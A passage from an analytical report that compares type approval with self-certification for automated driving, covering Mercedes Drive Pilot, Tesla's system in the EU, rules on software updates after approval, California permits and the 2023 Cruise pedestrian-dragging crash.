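Lane keeping systems approved under UN Regulation No. 157 have no well-known equivalent of Waymo's record. Manufacturers and approval authorities may hold useful unpublished figures from crash monitoring and the cars' event recorders.

A proper comparison would need the distance driven with the system active, the number of crashes over that distance and a human crash rate for the same motorways at similar speeds. It would also need a rule for crashes that happen just after the driver takes over. The American reporting order includes crashes in which the automation was engaged at any point in the preceding 30 seconds.

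Small fleets would make such a study slow. If 10,000 cars each drove 5,000 km a year with the system on, they would take almost nine years to cover the 272 million miles in the fatality calculation. The study would actually need more miles than that, because motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, and more still for a system that works only in traffic jams.

### Can a study credit the approval regime?

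None of these studies can show whether type approval or self-certification makes automated driving safer. An approved lane keeping system drives a private car on roads without pedestrians or cross traffic, and a human drives the rest of the journey. Waymo's cars are professionally maintained taxis on city streets, with remote staff who can advise them. If one group had fewer crashes per mile, the type of road alone could explain it.

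Even if the products were alike, a study would still need roughly 530 million miles under each regime to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in injury-crash rates, assuming rates close to Waymo's.

Comparing American states removes some of these problems, since Waymo runs much the same system in several of them. California requires a permit from its DMV, while Arizona does no technical review. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 71% in Phoenix, 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, which shows no clear advantage for either state. But this is a poor test of California's rules, because if California officials make Waymo fix a fault, passengers in Phoenix get the improved software too, and the comparison wouldn't show the benefit.

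Companies also differ under the same rules. Cruise and Waymo both operated driverless cars in San Francisco under California permits, and the DMV suspended Cruise in 2023. A difference in crashes between two regimes could easily reflect which companies operated in each, rather than the rules.

Authorities could use their own files to list the faults that reviewers found and made manufacturers correct before approval. This would show them directly what prior review catches, and they wouldn't have to wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

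## What happened when the same product met both regimes?

Mercedes-Benz and Tesla have each taken a driving system through both regimes, in opposite orders. Mercedes got German type approval for Drive Pilot, a level 3 lane keeping system, and brought it to two American states more than a year later. Tesla sold Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 driver assistance system, in the United States for over five years before a European authority approved it. Mercedes has since dropped Drive Pilot from its new models. EU countries may vote on Tesla's system on 15 December 2026.

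### Drive Pilot in Germany

Germany's KBA approved Drive Pilot in December 2021, the first approval anywhere under UN Regulation No. 157. According to Autovista24's *Mercedes-Benz gains type approval for L3 autonomous system* (2021), the system could drive at up to 60 km/h in congested traffic on just over 13,000 km of German roads. While it drove, the driver could write emails or watch a film on the car's display. Sales began in May 2022.

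The approval came less than a year after the regulation took effect, but the preparation had taken much longer. In 2017, Germany changed its road traffic law to allow level 3 systems, and the KBA spent several years helping to develop the UN rules. The KBA's president, Richard Damm, said the authority had "applied a strict standard". Outsiders can't easily check this, because the most important evidence can stay confidential. Mercedes also got its approval under the original version of the regulation, which set no minimum length for the road test.

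The car needed a lot of extra hardware. Mercedes-Benz's *Certification for SAE Level 3 system for U.S. market* (2023) lists a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), microphones that detect emergency vehicles and a sensor for wet roads. The steering, brakes and power supply have backups, so the car stays manoeuvrable if one of them fails while the driver is watching a film.

### Drive Pilot in Nevada and California

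Mercedes announced in January 2023 that Nevada had confirmed the system complied with state law, which relies on the manufacturer's own certification. California's DMV issued a deployment permit in June 2023. The first American customers could use the system in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first German customers.

| | Germany | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Type approval, December 2021 | Acceptance of the company's certification, January 2023 | Deployment permit, June 2023 |
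| Main evidence | Documents, process audit, track tests and a road test | The company's certification | An application with test information and certifications, which the DMV reviewed |
| Top speed at launch | 60 km/h | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| Roads | About 13,000 km of suitable roads, in congestion | Suitable freeways, in dense traffic | Suitable freeways, in dense traffic |
| Later top speed | 95 km/h | 40 mph | 40 mph |

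Neither state has a general 40 mph limit for such systems. But 40 mph is very close to the 60 km/h cap in the original UN regulation, so Mercedes probably sold Americans more or less the product it had developed for that cap. If so, a European rule affected the design of cars sold in states that never applied it.

After the treaty's parties raised the cap, Mercedes got the German version extended to 95 km/h. The American version was still limited to 40 mph when Mercedes withdrew it.

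### Why Mercedes dropped it

The facelifted S-Class appeared in January 2026 without Drive Pilot, and Mercedes has also removed the system from the revised EQS, the only other model that offered it. A spokesperson said, "We don't want to offer a system which, customer-wise, doesn't have much benefits" (quoted in Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*).

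The system's limits and price help explain why customers were unimpressed. Even in Nevada and California, it worked only on certain stretches of motorway, in daylight and good weather, with readable lane markings. Americans paid $2,500 a year for it. In Germany, the option cost between €5,000 and €9,000, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Raising the speed to 95 km/h did not help enough, which heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* attributes to the many remaining restrictions and the need to be ready to take over within seconds. Mercedes does not appear to have published sales figures, so it is unclear how few people bought the system.

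Mercedes also put part of the blame on regulation, telling WardsAuto that certifying a level 3 system state by state in the United States was a complex challenge. This may well have limited the American launch, but it can't be the main reason for the withdrawal, because Mercedes also dropped the system in Germany, where a single approval opened the way to other treaty countries.

Other carmakers came to a similar conclusion. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its level 3 system because demand is too low to make it profitable. Stellantis shelved its system in 2025, citing cost, limited consumer interest and the complexity of validation. Regulation accounts for at least part of that complexity, though a careful company would have to validate a level 3 system under any regime.

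Early in 2026 Mercedes was still planning a new level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h). By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying the company would skip level 3 and go to level 4, with production cars only after 2030.

Until then Mercedes is selling MB.Drive Assist Pro, a driver assistance system that can handle junctions, traffic lights and lane changes in cities. It drives in far more places than Drive Pilot did, but as a level 2 system it lacks the full set of backups needed at level 3. Both regimes require much less of manufacturers at level 2, which gives companies a reason to keep adding functions there, even though safety at that level depends on the driver paying attention to a car that rarely seems to need help.

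### Tesla's system in the United States

Tesla's Full Self-Driving has been available in the United States since the end of 2020, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026), and in April 2026 a subscription cost $99 a month. Tesla needed no federal approval to sell or update it. It also needed no state permit for automated driving, because the driver must supervise the system.

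### What Regulation No. 171 covers

In Europe, Tesla needed approval first. The relevant rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024 and covers driver assistance systems that continuously help with both steering and speed. It requires these systems to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. The systems must warn an inattentive driver and eventually stop the car if the driver does not react.

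The drafters acknowledged that this arrangement has a weakness, because drivers are more likely to trust a better system and may supervise it less closely. They also accepted that current monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

An authority assesses these systems in much the same way as it assesses lane keeping systems, but many of the requirements are less strict. The regulation uses "shall" for what a system must always do, "shall aim to" for what it should usually do, and "shall be designed to" where an authority can judge the design more easily than the performance.

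An automated lane keeping system must obey the traffic laws of the country it is in, while a driver assistance system need only be designed to follow them when it starts a manoeuvre itself. The drafters recognised that assistance systems might not be able to comply fully across so many countries, and they relied on the driver to comply where the system did not.

### The Article 39 route

Tesla's system did not fully fit even these rules, according to Finland's transport agency (Traficom, 2026). Existing law allows hands-off driving only on motorways, but Tesla's system does not require continuous physical involvement from the driver on other roads either. When the system cannot reliably determine the speed limit, it may adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic. Some provisions are also written for cars with separate assistance functions, which makes them hard to apply to Tesla's single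 "end-to-end" system.

The Dutch approval authority, the RDW, therefore also used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval. This article allows new technology that conflicts with existing requirements, in four steps:

1. The manufacturer shows a national authority that the technology is at least as safe, and protects the environment at least as well, as the existing rules require.
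2. The authority grants a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. Other EU countries may choose to recognise it.
3. The authority asks the European Commission to authorise the approval for the whole EU. Member states vote on this in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where it needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
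4. If the vote succeeds, the approval becomes valid throughout the EU. If it fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on motorways. Tesla's application matters more because it also covers cities and country roads, and because a successful vote will affect other manufacturers. Article 40 requires the Commission to adapt the ordinary rules to any technology it authorises. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which every manufacturer will be able to use the technology.

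The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit road safety group, objects to how the committee makes this decision. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that a vote on one company's product has effectively become a decision about the future of assisted driving. Yet the committee meets in private, and outsiders have no formal opportunity to comment. The criticism is fair, and the United States, despite relying on self-certification, has the more open procedure here because NHTSA must invite public comments on general exemptions.

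### Tesla's figures and the authority's own

The RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of examination and testing. Tesla's figures, as reported in Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*, include over 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers on board. The company also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. These figures measure how much work Tesla did, but not how often the system made a mistake or a human had to step in.

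The Dutch infrastructure minister faced questions about the approval in parliament on 16 June. The authority, RDW, then published its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which reports more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. By comparison, an authority may end the road test for a lane keeping system after 16 hours.

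The RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe with the system. It compared these data with data from recent Teslas without the system, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review the company's statistical analysis, which is much more scrutiny than accepting a manufacturer's claims. But 1.8 million km is about 1.1 million miles, less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed for a comparison with the average American driver, and humans were supervising the cars in this programme.

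The RDW's conclusion became more modest between April and June. In April it described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. In June it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the equivalence that Article 39 requires. Neither statement establishes that a driver with the system is safer than an attentive driver without it.

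The June account also gave early Dutch results. Nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km since the approval, an average of 600 km per car, "without any relevant incidents". At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce about 11 injuries over that distance, so a record without any would be encouraging. But the RDW did not define a "relevant" incident or specify whether the system was switched on for all 24 million km. It has asked Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly for now, which should produce better data.

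### Two versions under one name

Tesla has emphasised the billions of kilometres of real-world driving data behind its software, most of which presumably come from outside Europe. The RDW warned in April that the American and European versions are "not comparable one-to-one" because they use different software and have different functions. If that is right, the American record cannot show whether the European version is safe.

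Critics have still used the American record. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, sent to transport ministers in June, pointed to two open US investigations, one into cars running red lights. The RDW's distinction is a reasonable answer, since a different version may handle traffic lights differently.

It is a less convincing answer to concerns about drivers, because European drivers presumably get bored as easily as American ones. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The European monitoring may be stricter, but the public can't judge, because Tesla asked the authorities to keep its safety file sealed. The RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

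### Doubts in other countries

Finland's assessment in June was favourable overall. Traficom did not dispute the system's potential to reduce accidents and noted that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. Its doubts were mostly about what happens when the system is wrong.

If the car suddenly swerves on an icy road, a driver whose hands are in their lap has to reach for a steering wheel that may already be turning, grip it and correct the swerve while watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. The driver is the main safeguard against the system's errors, so even a short delay matters. Traficom was also worried about overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the cameras' view. Tesla warns in its manual that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp curves.

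The other main concern was speeding. Drivers could set the system to go up to 50% faster than the limit it had detected, so on an 80 km/h road it could reach 120 km/h. Tesla argued that the software sometimes misreads limits, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. The risk of misreading a limit justifies some tolerance, but hardly 50%.

Officials in Sweden, Denmark and Norway also had reservations, according to EVMagz, which relayed a Reuters report. They questioned how the system handled speed limits and icy roads, and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" would mislead people. Regulation No. 171 discourages marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading, but the RDW had approved the system with the name unchanged.

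Some countries recognised the Dutch approval without waiting for answers. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised it by 12 June, according to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). By early December about a dozen countries had, Italy the most populous among them, but Germany had not.

### The position in December 2026

France was among the most vocal critics. It first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced its own tests in September. The EU committee held two meetings without a vote. At the second, in October, it set aside only 25 minutes for the subject, according to Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (2026). The Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, as The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported.

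Meanwhile, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and cut the maximum speeding allowance from 50% to 10%. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, adds that the allowance now resets to zero whenever the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and that attention warnings come earlier. On 2 December Jakobi reported that, according to the Commission, everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

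Two days later the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), his ministry has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. French support makes a majority considerably more likely but does not guarantee one.

The other countries had more influence because Tesla's system needed an exemption. If it had fitted entirely within Regulation No. 171, mutual recognition would have required them to accept the Dutch approval without further tests, and the 50% allowance might have spread across Europe.

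### Delay, design, evidence and early risk

These two products suggest that some common assumptions about the two regimes are too simple. They cannot settle which regime is better, especially since one drove only in motorway traffic jams and the other drives almost anywhere under supervision.

Type approval does not always slow a product down. Drive Pilot reached German customers well before American ones, because a suitable UN regulation already existed and Mercedes chose to start at home. Tesla's European customers waited more than five years longer than its American ones, but the RDW's examination accounts for only about 18 months of that wait. For most of the time before the examination, Regulation No. 171 was not yet in force. Tesla's own announcements made the final stage look slower than it was. Levin (2025), in *Tesla Claims Full Self-Driving Is Coming to Europe Soon. Regulators Say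 Nope*, reported that the RDW disputed Tesla's claim that the regulator had committed to an approval in 2026.

Prior review had a clear effect on the design of Tesla's system. European officials got the company to lower the speeding allowance, tighten the monitoring and change the name before a vote it needed to win. American regulators can also force changes, but only once people are using the product. A similar effect is harder to find in Drive Pilot, because Mercedes developed it for the UN regulation from the start.

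Neither regime gave the public much evidence in advance. The Dutch authority examined far more than any American official did before Tesla's launch, but it published totals and conclusions without the underlying results. The American system produced more public information later, through crash reports and investigations, which is why European critics of Tesla cited American regulators.

Tesla's system exposed other road users in the United States to early risk from the end of 2020, with no official review beforehand. In Europe, the Netherlands was the first country to allow it, in April 2026, and more cautious countries could wait to see how it performed there. Waiting also does harm if the system prevents crashes, although ETSC argues that independent research has found no such benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

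Legal responsibility depended more on the level of automation than on the regime. Drivers were not responsible for the driving while Drive Pilot operated under its limited conditions, but Tesla's customers remain responsible in both markets, even when the software makes a mistake.

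## What happens when the software changes after approval?

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer that changes approved driving software first decides whether the change affects the approval. If it does, the approval authority must revise the approval documents, extend the approval or require a new one. US federal law doesn't require permission for an update, but California requires it for some changes, mostly to where, when and how fast a vehicle can drive itself.

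Manufacturers use updates to add functions as well as to fix faults. In a presentation on the new UN rules, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that manufacturers intended to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already registered. Without further rules, a car could have functions that nobody examined when the authority approved it.

UN Regulation No. 156 is meant to prevent this. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software updates. A manufacturer needs a valid approval under Regulation No. 156 before an authority can approve its automated lane keeping system under Regulation No. 157.

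### Auditing the company

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) requires the company to have a certificate for its "software update management system", meaning the procedures it uses to prepare, check, deliver and record updates. Each vehicle type also needs its own approval, which the authority grants only if the company has the certificate.

To get the certificate, the company describes its procedures, signs a declaration that they comply and demonstrates them to the authority or its technical service. Among other things, the procedures must allow it to:

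- identify every version of the software in an approved system, and the hardware it runs on;
- find out which other systems depend on the software it is changing;
- select the cars that should receive an update and confirm that it suits their last known configuration;
- assess whether the update affects anything an authority has approved;
- protect the update against tampering.

The company must also show that its methods for verifying and validating software are "appropriate". The regulation doesn't define what that means for a neural network, so the authority has to judge.

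The certificate is valid for up to three years. The authority can check the company at any time and withdraw the certificate if the company no longer complies. The company must report any change that affects the certificate and pass another assessment to renew it. If the certificate expires, the company's existing vehicle approvals remain valid, so a late renewal doesn't leave owners with unapproved cars.

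One authority can issue the certificate and another can approve the vehicle. Germany reported a case in which this had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and in March 2026 it proposed requiring the same authority to do both. GlobalAutoRegs records that Britain objected in April, saying this would have "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities and that no such rule exists for ordinary quality certificates such as ISO 9001. By early May, however, Britain had joined Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in proposing that an authority must refuse to approve a vehicle if it did not issue the certificate itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026).

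### Matching software to an approval

An inspector can see whether a car has different brakes, but not whether its software has changed. Regulation No. 156 therefore uses software identification numbers to link the software in a vehicle to the approval that covers it. The number for a lane keeping system is called the R157SWIN, after Regulation No. 157. The manufacturer chooses the number and enters it on the approval form.

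For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that number covers, before and after every update. The register includes data for checking that each file is genuine, such as a hash (a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents). An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. A manufacturer that doesn't store the number in the car must declare the software versions to the authority and make those readable instead.

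The software identification number (R157SWIN) has to change only when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Two cars with the same number may therefore run slightly different software. This could complicate a crash investigation, because the event recorder in a car with a lane keeping system may store the identification number instead of the exact software versions. Investigators would then need the manufacturer's records to learn which version the car was running.

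Authorities other than the one that granted the approval may not be able to see the register. GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* reports that Japan has asked whether they can. If they can't, an Italian authority investigating a crash in Italy would have to rely on the Dutch or German authority that approved the car for information about it.

The treaty's parties adopted a stricter version of Regulation No. 156 in late 2025, by 42 votes to 0 according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes one reading of this version, which would require a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles to assign a software identification number to every approval it assesses during the process, except for systems it doesn't plan to update. A further proposal would add software identification to the regulations on brakes, steering and other equipment. Lane keeping software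 works through the brakes and steering, so one update can affect several approvals.

### The manufacturer decides first

Before each software update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update will affect any approved system. It must check whether entries in the approval documents will need changing, whether the existing test results will still cover the vehicle, and whether any change to the car's functions will affect its approval. It must also check whether the update will affect other systems the car needs to operate safely.

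The manufacturer then records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, the result of the assessment and whether it asked an authority for approval. It must also confirm that the update has passed its own verification and validation. The authority can ask for these records, but the United Nations text does not require the manufacturer to submit them before every update.

The manufacturer is well placed to make this assessment because its engineers know the code and have the test data. It also has a reason to find that an update changes nothing important, since a significant change means more work and a delay. The audit is meant to guard against this bias, but it covers only the procedure and perhaps a sample of past decisions, so an authority may not learn of a wrong decision until something goes wrong on the road.

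### Installing the update

Regulation No. 156 is more specific about installation. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The car may start an update only if it has enough power to finish and to recover from a failure. If driving during the update could be dangerous, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the car until the update is finished. Updates that need skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, can go ahead only if a qualified person is present or in control.

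Before an update is installed, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user what it is for, what it changes and how long it will take. Afterwards, the manufacturer must be able to report whether the update succeeded. The authority or its technical service tests a vehicle to verify that these measures work.

These measures protect against corrupted files and cars that stop working during an update, but they provide no evidence about how well the new software drives.

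### Revision, extension or new approval

Regulation No. 157 covers changes to the lane keeping system itself. The manufacturer must notify the approval authority of "every modification" to the vehicle type. The regulation defines a type by the system's characteristics and design, and by features that "significantly influence" its performance, so a change to the code does not necessarily count as a modification to the type. In practice, the manufacturer is the first to decide whether a new version of the software changes any of these, through its assessment under Regulation No. 156.

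Once notified, the authority has three options:

- **Revision.** The authority issues corrected pages for the approval documents. It can do this if the recorded details have changed but it considers the modifications "unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects".
- **Extension.** The authority extends the existing approval if the change requires further inspections or tests, if it alters information on the approval form, or if the manufacturer wants approval under a newer version of the regulation.
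- **New approval.** The authority decides, in consultation with the manufacturer, that the existing approval can't cover the change.

The United Nations text doesn't specify how large an adverse effect must be to count as "appreciable", or when a change is too great for an extension. It also states that, for a revision, "the foot controls" must still meet the requirements. That condition has little to do with lane keeping software and was presumably left over from another regulation. In May 2026, Britain proposed deleting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

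The rules are also partly circular. A manufacturer must change the software identification number if a modification leads to an extension of the approval, and it needs an extension if information on the approval form, including that number, changes. Neither rule helps the manufacturer decide whether a particular change is important enough to start the process.

A manufacturer may get a separate approval for software for cars already on the road. This is useful if, for example, new cars have a different camera and need different software. The authority and the manufacturer should avoid repeating tests where possible. The manufacturer may also list the features that identify which older cars can take the new software, but under the regulation this list "may not be verified" by an authority.

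Part of the legal framework for cars already on the road is unfinished. The 1958 Agreement was written mainly for vehicles entering the market, but Regulation No. 156 requires authorities to be able to verify compliance later as well. A November 2025 action plan, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes examining how updates affect existing approvals and creating a numbering system for the resulting extensions. The working group still had the numbering system on its list in May 2026.

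### Old approvals under newer rules

The rules can also change after approval. When the 2023 version of Regulation No. 157 introduced new requirements, approvals under the original version did not lapse. Countries that apply the regulation must accept them until 1 September 2027 if they were first issued before 1 September 2023. After the 2027 date, each country may decide whether to keep accepting them.

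Mercedes-Benz's first approval for Drive Pilot was early enough to qualify, but the later 95 km/h version must have needed approval under the newer rules.

The 2027 date concerns whether countries must accept the old approvals. The regulation does not order manufacturers to switch off the system in cars they have already sold. Authorities must keep granting extensions under the older version, with no end date, so a manufacturer can keep updating an old system without meeting the newer requirements.

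This is a sensible compromise for safety fixes. An older car may lack the sensors that the new rules require, and its owner would be worse off if the manufacturer could no longer correct a fault. But the same provision lets a system keep changing for years under requirements that the treaty's parties have since replaced.

### Federal law in the United States

An American manufacturer generally needs no federal permission to update its driving software. It doesn't have to notify NHTSA in advance, register the new version or show that its old tests still apply, and there is no federal driving test for it to repeat. It may not, however, knowingly disable equipment that a federal standard requires, such as stability control.

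If the update fixes a safety defect, however, the usual recall duties apply. The update counts as the free repair that recall law requires, even if every car installs it remotely. The manufacturer can send out the fix without NHTSA's approval, but NHTSA can investigate later if the fix seems inadequate.

The manufacturer therefore makes the first decision in the United States too, but there it decides whether the old software was defective, whereas in Europe it decides whether the new software differs in a way that matters to the approval. An American manufacturer that treats a fix as a routine improvement avoids a public recall, at least until NHTSA disagrees.

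### California's list of changes

California's earlier rules already had a procedure for amending a deployment permit and a duty to report safety defects. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules adopted in April 2026, a company must get an amendment approved before it makes any of these changes:

- enabling a different level of automation;
- adding a type of road;
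- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h) above the permitted one;
- adding a geographical area;
- removing a restriction, such as one on driving in fog;
- adding a vehicle make or model;
- changing the permitted days or hours of operation.

The 2026 rules also require much more evidence for an amendment. The company must describe an updated safety case and support it with data from road tests or simulation. It must also drive at least 25,000 miles (about 40,000 km) under a testing permit, or 250,000 miles for heavy trucks and 10,000 for low-speed shuttles. By the 3/n rule, 25,000 miles without a crash would rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about one per 8,300 miles.

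Every item on the list concerns what the vehicle is or the conditions in which it may drive, not how the software makes decisions. A company could replace its entire perception network without an amendment if the vehicle model and the times and places it drives stay the same. The DMV's first draft would have covered many such changes by requiring a revised safety case after every material change, but the DMV dropped that requirement.

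The California DMV expects companies to keep refining the safety case for as long as the system is in use. The DMV may suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys automated functions not disclosed in its permit application. A deployment permit does not expire, so there is no renewal at which officials would routinely recheck the software.

California requires companies to certify that they will provide software updates at least once a year or as needed for safety, and in time for any change in traffic law. They must also keep their maps current. A manufacturer must not let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed every available update that the manufacturer has fully validated.

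### A retrained perception network

Suppose a carmaker sells a level 3 car with a lane keeping system in Germany and California. It retrains the neural network that recognises vehicles, using more images taken at night. The new version detects stopped cars in the dark much earlier, but in daylight it takes slightly longer to recognise that a car in the next lane is cutting in.

The binding cut-in formula in Regulation No. 157 allows a delay of 0.35 seconds before full braking. Suppose the approved software needed 0.20 seconds and the retrained version needs 0.30. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h and another enters its lane at 40 km/h, the old version needs a gap of 3.7 metres to avoid a collision, and the new one needs 4.2. The regulation requires the system to avoid the collision if the gap is more than about 4.5 metres, so the new version still passes.

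**UN approval.** Under Regulation No. 156, the carmaker first assesses the update itself. The update clearly affects an approved system, so the carmaker mainly has to decide whether the old test results still cover the car. Those tests measured a system that reacted differently, so its engineers would have a weak argument if they said the results still apply because the car still passes.

If the carmaker notifies the authority, a revision would be hard to justify without new tests. The authority has to consider whether the change is likely to have appreciable adverse effects, and the regulation has no provision for offsetting slower reactions to cut-ins with better performance at night. The authority would most likely repeat the cut-in tests, and perhaps some others, and then grant an extension. The carmaker would then change the R157SWIN, update its register and install the software. A new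 approval would be more likely if the update came with different sensors or a redesigned system.

Under US federal law, if the carmaker regards the retraining as an ordinary improvement, it can release the software without telling NHTSA. If the old version's poor night vision was a safety defect, the carmaker must announce a recall, and the same software becomes the remedy. The carmaker doesn't have to file anything in advance about the slower reaction to cut-ins. That becomes a federal matter if it leads to crashes that the company must report, or if the company or NHTSA concludes that it is itself a defect.

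In California, the carmaker needs no amendment if its permit already allows the car to drive itself at night. The update may even fall under the carmaker's duty to provide updates that improve safety. If the permit covers only daytime driving and the carmaker wants to add night driving, it needs an amendment, with an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. The DMV would then review a network it would not otherwise have looked at. If there is a recall, the carmaker must send the DMV a copy of its federal defect report on the day it files the report.

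### Does approval slow down safety fixes?

While the German authority tests the new software, German customers keep driving with the version that detects less at night. Regulation No. 157 sets no deadline for the authority's decision, and its provisions on modifications include no fast track for safety fixes. A carmaker could presumably disable the system at night in the meantime, but it would have to assess that change too.

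The harm from delaying a safety update depends on the size of the fleet. If 10,000 cars each drive 5,000 km a year with the system on, they cover about 2.6 million miles a month. At the average American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, they would have about two injuries a month. An update that prevented a tenth of these would prevent one injury every five months. With a million cars, a one-month delay would lead to about 20 injuries that the update would have prevented. Motorways are safer than the average road, so the real figures would probably be lower.

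But a review can stop a bad update before it reaches the whole fleet. Suppose each review takes a month and catches every bad update. Suppose also that nine updates in ten each make driving safer by the same amount, and the tenth makes it more dangerous by that amount. Reviewing all ten delays nine improvements by a month each, so the reviews are worthwhile only if the bad update would otherwise have stayed in use for more than nine months. If the authority catches only half of the bad updates, that threshold roughly doubles.

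Some faults would not last that long, because drivers notice within days if their cars start braking for no reason. But a small increase in serious crashes could go unnoticed for years, because even a large fleet has few of them. Prior review is therefore most useful for changes whose harm would be rare and severe. It also makes more sense for a retrained network than for a corrected warning message, because the effects of retraining are harder to predict.

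Authorities can already treat minor changes more quickly because they can choose between a revision and an extension. It is hard to judge how well this works without figures on how long they take to decide.

### Many small updates

The opposite risk is that the software changes a little at a time until it no longer resembles the system the authority approved. In the example, retraining increased the braking delay from 0.20 to 0.30 seconds. If a second update increases it to 0.40 seconds, the car needs a gap of 4.8 metres and breaks the rule, although neither update made much difference by itself.

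Regulation No. 156 offers some protection, because the manufacturer has to check whether an update adds or alters functions compared with the approved car, and whether the original test results still apply. A manufacturer that does this properly would notice the problem at the second update, but one that compares each version only with the previous one could miss it. Authorities could check for missed changes during an audit by asking the manufacturer to rerun the original cut-in tests on its latest software.

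The American rules contain no such comparison. Federal law has no approved version to compare with, and in California officials reviewed a description of the safety case that may be several years and dozens of updates old. During testing, the DMV's operating data could reveal a rise in hard braking or system failures, but after deployment companies no longer have to report hard braking regularly.

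The British and German proposal on safety management systems would make the UN checks more regular. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the May 2026 draft would require a manufacturer to show at least every three years that its safety management system still complies with Regulation No. 157 and that its staff use up-to-date methods and tools. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the treaty's parties are due to vote on this proposal in March 2027. Its *UN R171* (2026) describes a matching British proposal for driver assistance systems.

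The new duty would be an audit of the company's processes, so the authority would not have to test the current software. The duty would apply only when an authority grants an extension, so a manufacturer with an older approval could apparently avoid it as long as it judged every update too minor to need an extension.

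## What happens when an approved or permitted system proves unsafe?

In the United States, a state that issues permits can take a dangerous automated vehicle off its roads immediately, while a federal recall mostly requires the company to announce and carry out a fix. Under type approval, the authority can withdraw its approval and other countries can ban the product in the meantime, but no authority is publicly known to have withdrawn a lane keeping approval. Both methods depend on authorities learning what went wrong, which the company usually knows before they do.

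### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of Cruise.

The car had stopped after detecting the woman, but it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024). Pulling over, as the software then did, is sensible after most side impacts, because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard. Under NHTSA's 2017 guidance, a faulty vehicle should also preferably stop outside the active lane.

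The crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian. A fleet that has one such crash every five million miles has only about a 1% chance of having one during the 50,000 miles that California now requires in each phase of testing. A track test would have revealed the fault only if someone had thought to put a dummy under the car. United Nations rules require a lane keeping system to respond to a collision as national traffic law demands, for example by stopping. This gives an approval authority a reason to ask what the car does after a crash, though not necessarily after this kind of crash.

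### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed NHTSA, the California DMV and the mayor's office on 3 October. An engineer had posted the news in the company's chat at 3:45 that morning.

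At the briefings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. They planned to let the "video speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video fully and clearly.

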